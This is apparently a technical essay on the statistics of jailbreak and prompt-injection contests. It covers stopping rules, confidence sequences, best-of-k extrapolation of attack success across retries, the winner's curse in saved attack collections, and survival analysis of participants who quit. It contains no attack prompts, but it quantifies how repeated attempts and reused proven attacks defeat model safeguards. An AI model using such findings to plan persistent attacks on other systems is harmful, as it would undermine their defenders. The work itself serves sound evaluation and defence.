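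The share of participants who succeed on their first attempt approaches 27.5% in every row. An organiser who logs the order of attempts can calculate this estimate without extra data. It uses one attempt per person, so with 200 participants its standard error is about three percentage points, and it measures what people can do before they have learned anything about the target. Another option is to ask everyone for two successes on the same goal and average their Haldane estimates, each of which is unbiased. But an unskilled participant would need 40 attempts on average, and many would quit first. The organiser would know only that those who quit had not yet reached two successes, which is the censoring problem that survival analysis addresses.

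The 9.1% is the chance that an attempt drawn at random from the log was successful. Someone planning how many judges to hire might want that number, but it doesn't describe a typical participant.

### Organisers who watch the results

Organisers have stopping rules too. As results arrive, they can close a contest once the answer looks clear or extend it if it doesn't. When the DEF CON judge told a contestant that eight prompts were too few for a high prize, the judge was extending an experiment after seeing its first results.

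Suppose a developer states that 2% of attempts on its model succeed, and an organiser tests this claim at the usual 5% error rate. If the claim is true and she tests once, at a sample size fixed in advance, she has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it. If she instead tests after every fifth of the data and stops as soon as the result is significant, that chance rises to about 14%. With ten evenly spaced tests it is about 19%. These figures are lower than the sums of the individual error rates, 25% and 50%, because successive tests share most of their data. If she can keep collecting data and testing without limit, she is certain to reject the true claim eventually. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) points out that commercial websites have the same problem when they test two versions of a page and monitor the results continuously.

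Wald's solution, the sequential probability ratio test, lets the organiser check the results after every attempt. She picks two rates to tell apart, such as the developer's 2% and a worrying 5%. She keeps a running likelihood ratio, the probability of the results so far if the rate is 5% divided by their probability if it is 2%. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, and each failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. She accepts 5% when the ratio reaches 19 and 2% when it falls to 1/19. Otherwise she continues. The limit of 19 is 0.95/0.05, which keeps both kinds of error at about 5%.

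Under this rule, the test ends with a decision against the developer after four successes in the first 27 attempts, or in the developer's favour after 95 failures in a row. It takes roughly 200 attempts on average if either rate is correct, while a fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 385. Because the test compares only two rates, a true rate of 3% would make it take longer and still end in a wrong answer.

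Clinical trials usually use group-sequential limits instead. The investigators fix the number of looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each look than a single test would need. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the claim is true. With five equally spaced looks, requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time, instead of 0.05, keeps the overall error rate at 5%. Other limits are so strict at the first look that stopping there is almost impossible, but are close to the ordinary threshold at the last. Group-sequential limits suit a contest run in weekly waves, provided the organiser doesn't extend a five-week contest because the results are disappointing.

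### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size, chosen beforehand. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each attempt, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) describes the difference as the placement of "for all t", which is inside the probability statement for a confidence sequence. An organiser can therefore stop at any time and report the latest interval, so statisticians call these intervals *anytime-valid*. Howard and colleagues show that the guarantee holds even at a time chosen in hindsight, such as the day a model looked worst.

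One way to build a confidence sequence is the "method of mixtures". Take a candidate value of p and imagine a gambler who bets against it, starting with one unit of money. After s successes in n attempts the gambler has

M(p) = 1 / [(n + 1) · C(n, s) · pˢ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ]

where C(n, s) is the number of orders in which s successes can occur in n attempts. This is a likelihood ratio like Wald's, except that its numerator averages over all possible rates, with equal weight, instead of using one alternative. If p is the true rate, the bet is fair, so the gambler's expected wealth after the next attempt equals the wealth before it. Someone who starts a fair game with one unit and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 units. The organiser therefore discards each value of p when its gambler reaches 20, and the interval is what remains. The true value has at least a 95%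 chance of never being discarded.

Suppose that 10 of the first 100 attempts succeed. The method gives an interval from 2.9% to 22.8%, while the ordinary interval runs from 4.1% to 15.9%. After 100 successes in 1,000 attempts, the method's interval runs from 6.9% to 13.8% and the ordinary one from 8.1% to 11.9%. Allowing the organiser to look at any time makes the interval almost twice as wide. This fits Howard and colleagues' finding that a good confidence sequence can stay within a factor of two of the ordinary width over a very large range of sample sizes.

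They also give a formula that needs no search over candidate values. For outcomes that are either success or failure, it puts the limits at the observed rate plus or minus

0.85 · √[(ln ln(2n) + 0.72 · ln(10.4/α)) / n]

with α = 0.05 for 95% confidence. At 1,000 attempts this is 6.5 points either way, much too wide to be useful for a rate of 10% or less, because the formula allows for the most variable case, a rate of 50%. Howard and colleagues recommend it only when simplicity is vital, and offer others that adjust to the variability in the data.

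### What anytime-valid methods do not repair

All of these methods protect only against someone choosing when to stop by looking at the recorded results, and they assume that the record is complete. Suppose the true success rate is 10% and participants leave half of their failures out of the log, perhaps because they practised on a private account. For every 10 successes, the log will hold 45 failures instead of 90, and the confidence sequence will converge on about 18%. A confidence sequence built only from the submissions in Dziemian and colleagues' contest would likewise narrow around 12.8% and soon exclude the per-attempt rate of 3.2%.

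Changing skill is also a problem, because the gambler's bet is fair only if p stays the same, and participants improve with practice. Howard and colleagues' simpler formula does not need a constant rate, or even independent attempts. When the chance of success varies, its intervals cover the average chance over the attempts made so far. That average combines beginners' first attempts with experienced participants' hundredth, and it changes as the contest goes on. The interval also doesn't show whether a rising rate comes from learning or from weak participants leaving.

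Anytime validity also doesn't give each person equal weight. In the example with two skill levels, where everyone continues to a first success, the intervals would shrink around 9.1% and eventually exclude the equal-weight average of 27.5%. They are even less informative about people like Paul, who never entered.

### Do Bayesians need a correction?

The methods above are frequentist. Frequentists judge a procedure by how often it would go wrong over many repetitions. A Bayesian instead starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing what is plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a *posterior*. Many Bayesians think the posterior needs no correction for optional stopping, a view known as the Stopping Rule Principle. Pilditch (2026) relies on this view in *Knowing When to Stop*.

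Supporters of the principle argue that the data affect the posterior only through the likelihood, and that the stopping rule changes the likelihood only by a constant factor, which cancels. Suppose a participant has four successes in 40 attempts, the last of them a success. She may have planned to make 40 attempts or to stop at her fourth success. In both cases the likelihood is proportional to p⁴(1 − p)³⁶, and with a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the posterior mean is 5/42, or 11.9%. The unbiased frequentist estimate is 10% under the first plan and 3/39, or 7.7%, under the second. Supporters find it strange that an estimate of a model's weakness should depend on what a participant planned to do if her results had been different, especially when nobody can check.

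Critics reply by comparing two people. The first attacks a model until her first success. The second attacks the same model separately and stops whenever the first one does, so they always make the same number of attempts. If p is 10%, the first person's success rates will average 25.6% over many repetitions and the second person's 10%. The second person's results seem obviously more trustworthy, yet the Bayesian treats identical records from the two in the same way. The critics conclude that optional stopping produces unrepresentative samples and that the Bayesian formula doesn't account for this.

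The comparison is fair, but it weakens the Bayesian case less than it seems to. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian estimates average about 27% for the first person and 21% for the second. Most of the first person's excess over 10% therefore comes from the prior, under which the expected success rate is 50%, and the rest comes from the stopping rule. Bayesians would add that the critics hold p at 10% in every repetition, whereas the Bayesian guarantee also averages over p. If models' true rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average true rate among all participants who succeeded at once and got a posterior mean of 67% would be 67%, whatever the stopping rule.

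So the dispute is about whether to trust the prior. A developer who has good reasons for a prior and wants to know whether to continue testing can reasonably ignore the stopping rule. The case for a frequentist guarantee seems stronger for published contest figures. Readers who see a 95% interval beside each model's name will expect it to be right 95% of the time for models like these, and they have not agreed to anyone's prior.

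The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If a participant quits because of something the data don't record, such as a friend's report that the model is unbreakable, the decision to stop is itself evidence, so a Bayesian has to model it. In the example with two skill levels, a Bayesian who assumes the same p for everyone will also get 9.1%. To avoid that, the Bayesian needs a model with a separate p for each participant.

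### The UK AI Security Institute's stopping tool

Pilditch applies the Bayesian view in optstop, a software tool that the UK AI Security Institute released in 2026 to save computing time. Evaluators usually run every test item the same number of times. With optstop, they calculate a *credible interval*, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, as results come in, and stop when it is narrow enough, which in the published tests meant less than five percentage points wide. The default is a 97% interval. The tool applies this rule to single items and to groups of items. For groups, it uses a hierarchical model, which estimates a separate success rate for each item but pulls the estimates for items with little data towards the group's average. A backup rule ends sampling when the interval has practically stopped shrinking.

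Stopping once an estimate is precise enough can bias it, even though the rule doesn't aim at any particular answer. An interval near 0% narrows quickly, so a run that begins with unlucky failures tends to end early, before the rare successes arrive. In Shin and colleagues' formula, this makes the covariance between the estimated rate and the sample size positive, so the estimate is too low on average. To counter this, Pilditch has the tool multiply the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold when the estimated rate is below 1%. The interval must then narrow to one percentage point before the run can stop.

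Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, with three types of score and three levels of performance. Each evaluation ran to its full length of about 2,000 trials while the software recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, or 59% to 84% when the score was simply right or wrong. The scores at those stopping points differed from the full scores by 0.6 points on average, and a pooled analysis showed almost no systematic shift.

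That comparison takes the full run as the standard, and doesn't show that the intervals contain the true value as often as they should. In a separate simulation of right-or-wrong scores, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes the gap to small samples and stresses that the tool guarantees an interval's width, not its coverage. That is a fair description of the software, but publishing those intervals as 94% intervals still misleads readers. The Bayesian defence is also incomplete for single items, because the Stopping Rule Principle requires a fixed prior and the tool adjusts the items' prior to the data as they arrive. Pilditch acknowledges this, but argues that the prior hardly matters by the time an item stops and that decisions about whole groups do use fixed priors.

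The tool would not work well on a live contest. It requires the evaluator to present items in random order and the observations to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Contestants choose their own order and learn as they go. The tool is better suited to replaying a fixed set of attacks collected from a contest, because the organiser can then meet both conditions.

Even there, very secure models are hard to evaluate. An interval one point wide can't separate a success rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, although the second model is twice as easy to break. Haldane's design would do better because its error shrinks with the rate. The lowest score in the nine settings was about 5%, so the extra caution for rates below 1% never came into play, and Pilditch had to test it separately. To keep its calculations stable, the hierarchical model for right-or-wrong scores also sets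 a minimum success rate of 0.25% for each item, which is above the 0.2% that Schneier quotes for Claude Opus 5.

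## Retrying until something works: from one attempt to many

Most attackers can try again with little effort, so a defender often needs to know the chance of at least one success in k attempts rather than in one. Evaluators seldom have enough attempts on each goal to measure this directly when k is large, and calculating it from the success rate per attempt can easily overestimate it by a factor of eight.

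### One average, many curves

If every attempt at a goal works with the same probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. In 90 attempts, it has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once, although the attack itself is no better.

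When p differs between goals, the evaluator has to apply the formula to each goal and then take the average:

1 − E[(1 − p)ᵏ]

Putting the average p into the first formula would give a different result. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, failed in 0.5% of attempts in the 2026 contest. If p were 0.5% for every goal, an attacker who made 100 attempts at one goal would succeed 39% of the time. If p were instead 10% for one goal in twenty and zero for the rest, the average would still be 0.5%, but the attacker would succeed on only 5% of goals, because 100 attempts would almost always work on a weak goal and never on any other.

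Differences between goals always lower the chance of success within a given number of attempts, because extra attempts add nothing on goals that are already broken or can't be broken. The fixed-p formula therefore gives the highest possible chance for a given average success rate per attempt, as long as nobody learns between attempts. The lowest possible chance is the average itself, which occurs if every goal either always fails or always succeeds. If an evaluator knows only that the average is 0.5%, the chance of success within 100 attempts could be anywhere from 0.5% to 39%.

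The 39% figure applies to an attacker who picks a new goal at random for every attempt and is satisfied with any success. That attacker has a 39% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, however p varies across goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives both cases. The evaluator therefore needs to decide whether the attacker cares about one particular goal or would accept success on any goal.

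Because of this spread, published success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the fixed-p formula predicts. On the Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. The formula predicts 99% within 100 attempts, but the reported figure was 63%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 3.1% in one attempt. The formula predicts 38% within 15 attempts, but the reported figure was 20%.

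Chouldechova and colleagues produced the same effect in an experiment. They took 100 harmful requests, varied the settings that control how randomly two Llama 2 models choose their words, and collected 49 responses per request at each setting. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose considerably with randomness, because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. In another test, they repeated 160 plain requests 50 times each, and one of the models complied at least once with 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model with a similar number of tries, although with a different judge. Much of that method's apparent success may have come from the retries.

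### Fitting the spread

If an evaluator has made at least k attempts at every goal, no model of the spread is necessary. With b attempts and s successes at a goal, the unbiased estimate of success within k is

1 − C(b − s, k) / C(b, k)

where C(b, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of b. The formula gives the share of those choices that include a success. With two successes in 20 attempts, the chance of success within five is 44.7%. The number of attempts must be fixed in advance, so the formula does not suit logs in which people stopped at their first success.

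For a k larger than b, the usual remedy is the *beta-binomial model*. It assumes that the success probabilities of the goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and an average of α/(α + β). Under this model, the chance of success within k attempts is

1 − [β/(α + β)] · [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] · … · [(β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)]

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all earlier ones did. After i failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt works is α/(α + β + i). This chance falls with every failure because a run of failures is evidence that the goal was one of the hard ones to begin with, not because the goal has become harder.

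The table compares two Beta distributions with the two earlier cases. All four have the same average.

| Spread of p between goals | Within 1 | Within 10 | Within 100 | Within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal at 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| Beta, α = 0.5, β = 99.5 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 29% | 70% |
| Beta, α = 0.05, β = 9.95 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 12% | 21% |
| One goal in twenty at 10%, the rest at zero | 0.5% | 3.3% | 5% | 5% |

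At large k, the share of goals still unbroken shrinks in proportion to k^(−α), a result that *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also derives. Halving the unbroken share takes four times as many attempts if α is 0.5, and 32 times as many if α is 0.2. (Feng and colleagues derive the same law, but at one point their text has it backwards and associates a small α with fast growth.)

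To fit the model, the evaluator records the number of attempts n and successes s for each goal. The probability of that record is

C(n, s) · B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, available in any statistics package. The evaluator multiplies these probabilities over all goals and lets a computer find the α and β that make the product largest. Goals can have different numbers of attempts, and it does no harm if people stopped at a success, because that changes the likelihood only by a constant factor. It does do harm if people avoided certain goals because they could tell in advance that they were hard.

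Estimating p for each goal as s/n and putting that into the fixed-p formula would be simpler, but any goal with no successes would get an estimate of zero and be treated as unbreakable, however many attempts were made. A goal with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, yet it would almost certainly be broken within 1,000.

Feng and colleagues measured how much this matters by running three automated attackers on 159 harmful requests against two models and scoring the results with two judges, for twelve combinations in all. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would be broken within 1,000, then made the 1,000 attempts to check. The simple method was off by 12.04 percentage points on average and never overestimated. Their beta-binomial method was off by 1.66 points. Its best version starts from the measured share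 of requests broken within n attempts and uses the beta-binomial model only to multiply the unbroken share by (n/N)^α, where N is the larger number of attempts. For example, if 60% of requests are broken within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the predicted share for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

The same data show that rankings can change with the number of attempts allowed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attacker was weaker than another with a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues also found a reversal, in which one method led another by 32 points when it could draw up to 25 responses and the other only one, but trailed by 50 points when both could draw five. However, the experiment also changed how the first method organised its search.

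Feng and colleagues' result is good evidence that the method works under favourable conditions. But in half of the twelve combinations, the true figure at 1,000 attempts was above 97%, so any method that predicts a high number would be nearly right. The largest error, six points, came at a true value of 89%. None of the combinations included a model that still resisted most goals after 1,000 attempts, which is the case developers of well-defended models most need to predict.

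In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) support the approach with other data. They had 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and harmful requests, and predicted success at large budgets from a small sample. The beta-binomial fit was the most accurate. A common alternative, fitting a straight line to the results on logarithmic scales, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. They also recommend giving each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, since the hard problems determine the success rate at large k.

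### Where extrapolation fails

A Beta distribution doesn't allow for goals that can never be broken, so the model always predicts that every goal will eventually be broken. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 automated attempts at each of 100 harmful requests on one defended model, and 85 of the requests remained unbroken. Some of those may be impossible to break, and others just hard. Feng and colleagues extend the model so that a fraction of goals has a success probability of exactly zero, and the predicted share of broken goals levels off below 100%.

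That fraction is hard to estimate. The last two rows of the table differ by only a fifth of a percentage point within 10 attempts, but by a factor of four within 1,000. An evaluator with ten attempts per goal could hardly tell them apart, and even with 100 attempts per goal, a probability of zero looks much like one of 0.01%. No formula solves this, because the data don't contain the information needed to distinguish them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead uses extreme value statistics to extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in a sample, but this also assumes that future queries will resemble past ones.

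Errors by the judge also build up over many attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failures, a goal that nobody can break will appear broken within 100 attempts 63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues had a Llama 2 model answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, with no jailbreak. A judge that looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, while an AI judge with written criteria counted 25. In the main test, neither judge had counted any. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, which a search for refusal phrases can't detect. Evaluators therefore need to check a judge's error rate at the number of attempts they will report.

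For human attackers, the more serious problem is that attempts are not independent. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which one attempt makes use of earlier ones, but contestants build on their earlier attempts all the time. Suppose a participant starts with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, and practice doubles that chance after every 25 attempts. Her chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is then 85%, compared with a maximum of 39% without learning.

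Learning raises the observed success rate of later attempts, while differences in difficulty between goals lower it because participants achieve the easy goals first. A flat success rate over a contest could mean that neither effect is present or that they cancel out. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes on each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. But for several models the line steepened between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, which no fit to the first 4,000 could have predicted. Participants may have discovered a strategy and then reused it.

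A falling success rate is just as ambiguous. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested the models with automated attackers that refine each attack in steps. For one attacker, 247 of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 came at the first step. The study concludes that further refinement brings diminishing returns. That may be true, but the same pattern would appear if refinement had no effect and the attacker achieved the easy goals first.

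One way to test for learning is to compare a series of adaptive attempts with independent repeats of the first one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) did this with an automated attacker and found that ten adaptive turns were no better than ten independent first attempts. The test would be hard to run on people because they cannot forget their first attempt.

*IH-Challenge* (2026), an OpenAI paper on training models to put their operators' instructions above those of users, contains some of the few published figures on human retries. The 127 paid attackers each worked on ten combinations of a system and a type of task. Everyone who beat a combination split its bounty, usually $510, so attackers had a reason to keep their methods secret.

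| System | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt | Fixed-p prediction | Actual success per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 1.5% | 39% | 36.2% |
| The same model after extra training | 52 | 0.4% | 19% | 11.7% |
| The trained model with a monitor | 43 | 0.2% | 8% | 7.1% |

The predictions, calculated here from the paper's averages, are too high in every row, as expected if tasks or people differ. This is only weak evidence of such differences, because unequal numbers of attempts would also lower the actual figure. The published rates per attempt are hard to interpret too. For the first system, 36.2% divided by 33 attempts is 1.1%, so the paper's 1.5% must count repeated successes or average the rates in some other way.

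As in the Gray Swan contests, unequal numbers of attempts also distort comparisons between systems. People made over 50% more attempts on the trained model than on the original, so the fall from 36.2% to 11.7% probably understates the improvement. They made fewer attempts with the monitor, so part of the further fall to 7.1% could reflect less effort.

### Collections of attacks that worked once

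Organisers often turn a contest into a benchmark by saving the successful attacks and trying them on other models. After the 2025 contest, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* used a stricter AI judge to remove doubtful cases, then selected 4,700 attacks, up to five for each pairing of a model and a scenario, and tested them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the attacks succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten per scenario, the success rate was close to 100% for most models, and 10 to 100 attacks were enough to succeed in nearly every scenario on nearly every model.

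Here k counts proven attacks, so the curve describes an attacker who already has a good collection, and it starts far above the contest's rate of 3.4% per attempt. The curve must also end high for the models that took part in the contest, since the collection holds about 107 attacks per scenario and 100 queries use nearly all of them, including those chosen because they had beaten the model being tested. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the contest, are more informative, and the attacks worked well on them too.

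Keeping only the attacks that worked introduces a bias known as the *winner's curse*. The name comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. For example, an organiser might have 1,000 attacks, of which 50 work 60% of the time and 950 work 2% of the time. She tries each once and keeps those that succeed, on average 30 of the strong attacks and 19 of the weak ones. All 49 have a 100% success rate so far, but only about 37.5% will work on a second try. If p is an attack's success rate, the expected success rate of the kept attacks on a second try is E[p²]/E[p]. This is higher than the average for all attacks but below 100%, unless every attack either always works or never works.

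The organiser has also discarded 20 strong attacks that happened to fail. This does not change the contest's average success rate per attempt, because lucky and unlucky results balance out over all attempts. The bias appears only when someone selects attacks by their results and then quotes those same results.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) states the general rule that when the best of several candidates is chosen by a noisy measurement, its measured advantage overstates its true advantage, and the excess grows with the noise and the number of candidates. A contest that tries each of a quarter of a million attacks once has very many candidates and a very noisy measurement of each.

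Dziemian and colleagues observed the effect when they reran their 2,679 saved attacks and many failed on the same model they had originally beaten. At least half of the attacks that had beaten the Claude and GPT models worked on them again, about the same rate as for some of the weakest models in the contest. So although successful attacks on robust models are much rarer, they are not especially likely to be flukes.

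Across all the saved attacks, the share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B. The paper calls these transfer rates, but they include reruns on the model where each attack was found. The reruns make a real difference to the Opus rate, because the 2.5% amounts to about 67 successes and 44 of the saved attacks came from Opus itself. If at least half of those 44 worked again, they account for 22 or more of the 67 successes, and attacks found on other models worked on Opus at most 1.7% of the time. The 53% for Qwen applies only to this collection of proven attacks, most of which came from the weaker models.

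*The Great Pretender* (2026) objects that a success in a single trial counts the same whether the attack works once in ten tries or every time, and proposes to count an attack as successful only if it passes all of k repeats. This removes flukes, but it measures the chance that every try succeeds, pᵏ, instead of the chance that at least one does, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A defender would be unwise to ignore an attack that works 60% of the time, yet it would pass five repeats in a row only 8% of the time.

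A better remedy is to rerun each saved attack a fixed number of times, leave out the original success, and report the share of reruns that worked. This gives an unbiased estimate of p for every attack. If the organiser then picks the best attack, she needs a new set of reruns for it, because selecting the highest score biases that score upward again. Among 100 attacks that each work half the time, the best score after 20 reruns each will average about 77%.

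Rerunning each of the 2,679 attacks 20 times on all 13 models would take almost 700,000 runs, more than twice as many as all the attempts in the contest. Even then, the estimated success rate of an attack that works half the time would have a standard error of 11 percentage points. Dziemian and colleagues say they would prefer repeated trials, but the volume made it impractical to run each attack more than once per model. Rerunning each attack 20 times only on the model where it was found would take about 54,000 runs, a fifth of the contest's total. An organiser with less money could rerun a random sample of the saved attacks, which is enough to estimate how far the collection as a whole overstates the attacks' reliability.

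## Time to first success when some people quit: survival analysis

An organiser can rerun a saved attack as often as her budget allows, but she can't make a volunteer keep trying. If someone quits after ten failed attempts, she knows only that this person would have needed more than ten to succeed. Statisticians call such a record *censored*. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial early or are still alive when it ends, and their standard solution is survival analysis. In a contest, the analysis covers the time to a first success instead of the time to death, measured in attempts, hours or days.

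### Ten participants

Suppose ten people attack the same goal. Four succeed, at attempts 2, 5, 8 and 20. The other six quit after 3, 5, 10, 10, 30 and 40 failed attempts. The organiser wants to know how many attempts a typical participant needs.

If she looks only at the winners, the median is 6.5 attempts. This leaves out 98 failed attempts by the other six people, two of whom tried for longer than any winner did.

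Survival analysis uses those attempts too. The *hazard* at attempt n, written hₙ, is the chance of succeeding at that attempt for someone who has failed all the earlier ones. The *survival curve* S(n) is the chance of still having no success after n attempts. A person without a success after n attempts has failed each one in turn, so

S(n) = (1 − h₁) · (1 − h₂) · … · (1 − hₙ)

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, estimates the hazard at each attempt as the fraction of people making that attempt who succeed. It then multiplies together one minus each hazard to estimate the probability of not having succeeded yet. If nobody succeeds at an attempt, its estimated hazard is zero and the curve stays flat.

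| Attempt | People who made it | Successes | Estimated hazard | Still without a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 78.8% |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 43.8% |

All ten people made attempt 2 and one succeeded, so the curve falls to 90%. Eight people made attempt 5, because one had already succeeded and another had quit after three attempts. One of the eight succeeded, which lowers the curve to 90% × 7/8, or 78.8%. The person who quit after five attempts still counts at this step because they made the fifth attempt and failed. Six people made attempt 8 and one succeeded, which lowers the curve to 78.8% × 5/6, or 65.6%. Three people made attempt 20 and one succeeded, which lowers it to 65.6% × 2/3, or about 44%.

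The estimated chance of success by attempt 20 is therefore 56%. The median is the first attempt at which the curve reaches 50% or less. Here that is attempt 20, about three times the winners' median.

The estimator in effect divides each quitter's weight equally among the people who continue. The one person who succeeds at attempt 20 therefore counts as 2.2 people, and the standard error at that point is about 21 percentage points. If that person had quit one attempt earlier, the curve would have stayed at 66% and the organiser could not have estimated a median.

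### When quitting is informative

The Kaplan–Meier estimate is sound if, at every attempt, the people who quit would have had the same chances afterwards as the people who continued. This can hold even when people quit because of their failures, since everyone still trying for a first success at a given attempt has the same record of failures. For example, if all participants leave after ten failures, or toss a coin after each one to decide whether to continue, the curve is still right for as long as enough people remain.

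Kaplan–Meier estimates can be badly biased when people quit for a reason that is related to their chances of success but missing from the log, such as their skill or a feeling that they are getting close. This is called *informative censoring*. In the earlier example with two skill levels, half of the participants succeed in 50% of attempts and half in 5%, so 70% would succeed within ten attempts if everyone continued. If the unskilled participants all leave after one attempt, the later hazards come only from skilled participants, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate for ten attempts is 99.9%. If the skilled participants instead leave after one attempt for a better-paid target, the estimate is 54%.

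The organiser can't tell from the log which of these happened, because the people who quit never made the attempts that would settle the question. But the organiser can work out how large the error could be. Of the ten people above, four quit before attempt 20. The success rate by attempt 20 is 40% if none of the four would have succeeded by then, and 80% if all of them would have. The people who quit after 30 and 40 attempts don't widen this range, since they had already failed 20 times. The Kaplan–Meier figure of 56% is equivalent to assuming that about 1.6 of the four would have succeeded.

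A larger crowd that behaves the same way shrinks the standard error but leaves the bounds at 40% and 80%. The organiser can get narrower bounds by estimating the share of people who succeed by an earlier attempt. By attempt 5, for example, two people had succeeded and only one had quit too soon to tell, so the bounds are 20% and 30%. The bounds on the median are much wider. It could be as low as 8 attempts, and if the quitters would never have succeeded, there is no median.

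She can also try assumptions between the extremes that seem plausible. If quitters would have been half as likely to succeed by attempt 20 as the estimator assumes, the success rate is 48%. Better still, she could pay a random sample of quitters to come back and finish their 20 attempts, then use their results instead of an assumption.

### Differences in skill and goals nobody can reach

Differences in skill make the hazard fall over time, just as differences between goals did in the beta-binomial model. In the example with two skill levels, the hazard falls from 27.5% at the first attempt to 8% at the fifth and 5% at the tenth, even though each participant's chance of success is the same on every attempt.

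*Frailty models* allow for this. The name comes from studies of mortality, in which the frailest people tend to die first. Each participant's hazard is a common baseline hazard times a personal multiplier, the frailty, which averages 1 across participants. If the multipliers follow a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves for positive numbers) with variance θ, and the hazard per attempt is small, the survival curve for the whole group is

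S(n) = [1 + θ · H(n)]^(−1/θ)

where H(n) is the sum of the baseline hazards up to attempt n. Take 100 attempts with a baseline hazard of 3% each, so that H is 3. If everyone is equally skilled, 5% of participants will still have no success. With θ = 1, 25% will have none, and with θ = 4, 53%.

A frailty model needs data on several goals per person to show whether the hazard falls because strong participants have left or because everyone is running out of ideas. If the people who break one goal quickly also break the others quickly, differences in skill probably explain much of the fall. Data on several goals also help with informative censoring, because a weak participant who quits one goal early will usually have a weak record on the others.

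Some participants might never succeed, however long they tried. Medical statisticians use *cure models* for the corresponding case of patients who will never relapse. If π is the share who never succeed and S₀ is the survival curve for the rest,

S(n) = π + (1 − π) · S₀(n)

The curve then levels off at π. In the example of ten people, it is flat at 44% from attempt 20 to attempt 40, but only two people made any attempts in that range, so this is weak evidence that 44% of participants can't break the goal. The ten people had four successes in 133 attempts, or 3% per attempt. If every attempt had that chance of success, the last two people would have failed all 30 of their remaining attempts about 40% of the time. To estimate π, the organiser needs many people who continue long after successes stop.

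### Bans, claimed prizes and late arrivals

Censoring a participant means assuming that they could still have succeeded later. Some events rule that out, such as an organiser banning the participant, a developer repairing the fault, or someone else claiming a prize that only the first winner can have. Statisticians call these events *competing risks*, and whether to treat them as censoring depends on the research question.

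Suppose the two people who left after ten attempts did so because the organiser had banned them. The Kaplan–Meier figure of 56% estimates the share of participants who would succeed by attempt 20 if there were no bans. To estimate the share who succeed when bans do happen, the organiser calculates, for each attempt, the chance that a participant reaches it without a success or a ban and then succeeds, and adds up these chances. The first three successes still contribute 10, 11.25 and 13.1 percentage points. But two of the five people still trying at attempt 10 now count as unable to succeed, so the success at attempt 20 contributes 13.1 points instead of 21.9, and the total is 47.5%. A developer that bans suspicious accounts in ordinary use may care more about this second estimate.

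If she treats every decision to quit as a competing event, the answer is 40%. This is the success rate for a crowd whose members keep trying for as long as they choose. The per-task success rates in OpenAI's IH-Challenge paper are of the same kind, since attackers chose how many attempts to make.

Models can also enter a contest late, as GPT-5.1 did halfway through the indirect prompt injection contest. Suppose model A is available from day 1 and model B from day 11, with 40 scenarios each, and participants break 20 of A's scenarios in the first ten days. The survival rate for those ten days is 50%, because participants could attack only A's scenarios. Dividing by all 80 scenarios would wrongly give 75%. Survival analysis avoids this error by counting each scenario only from the day it becomes available.

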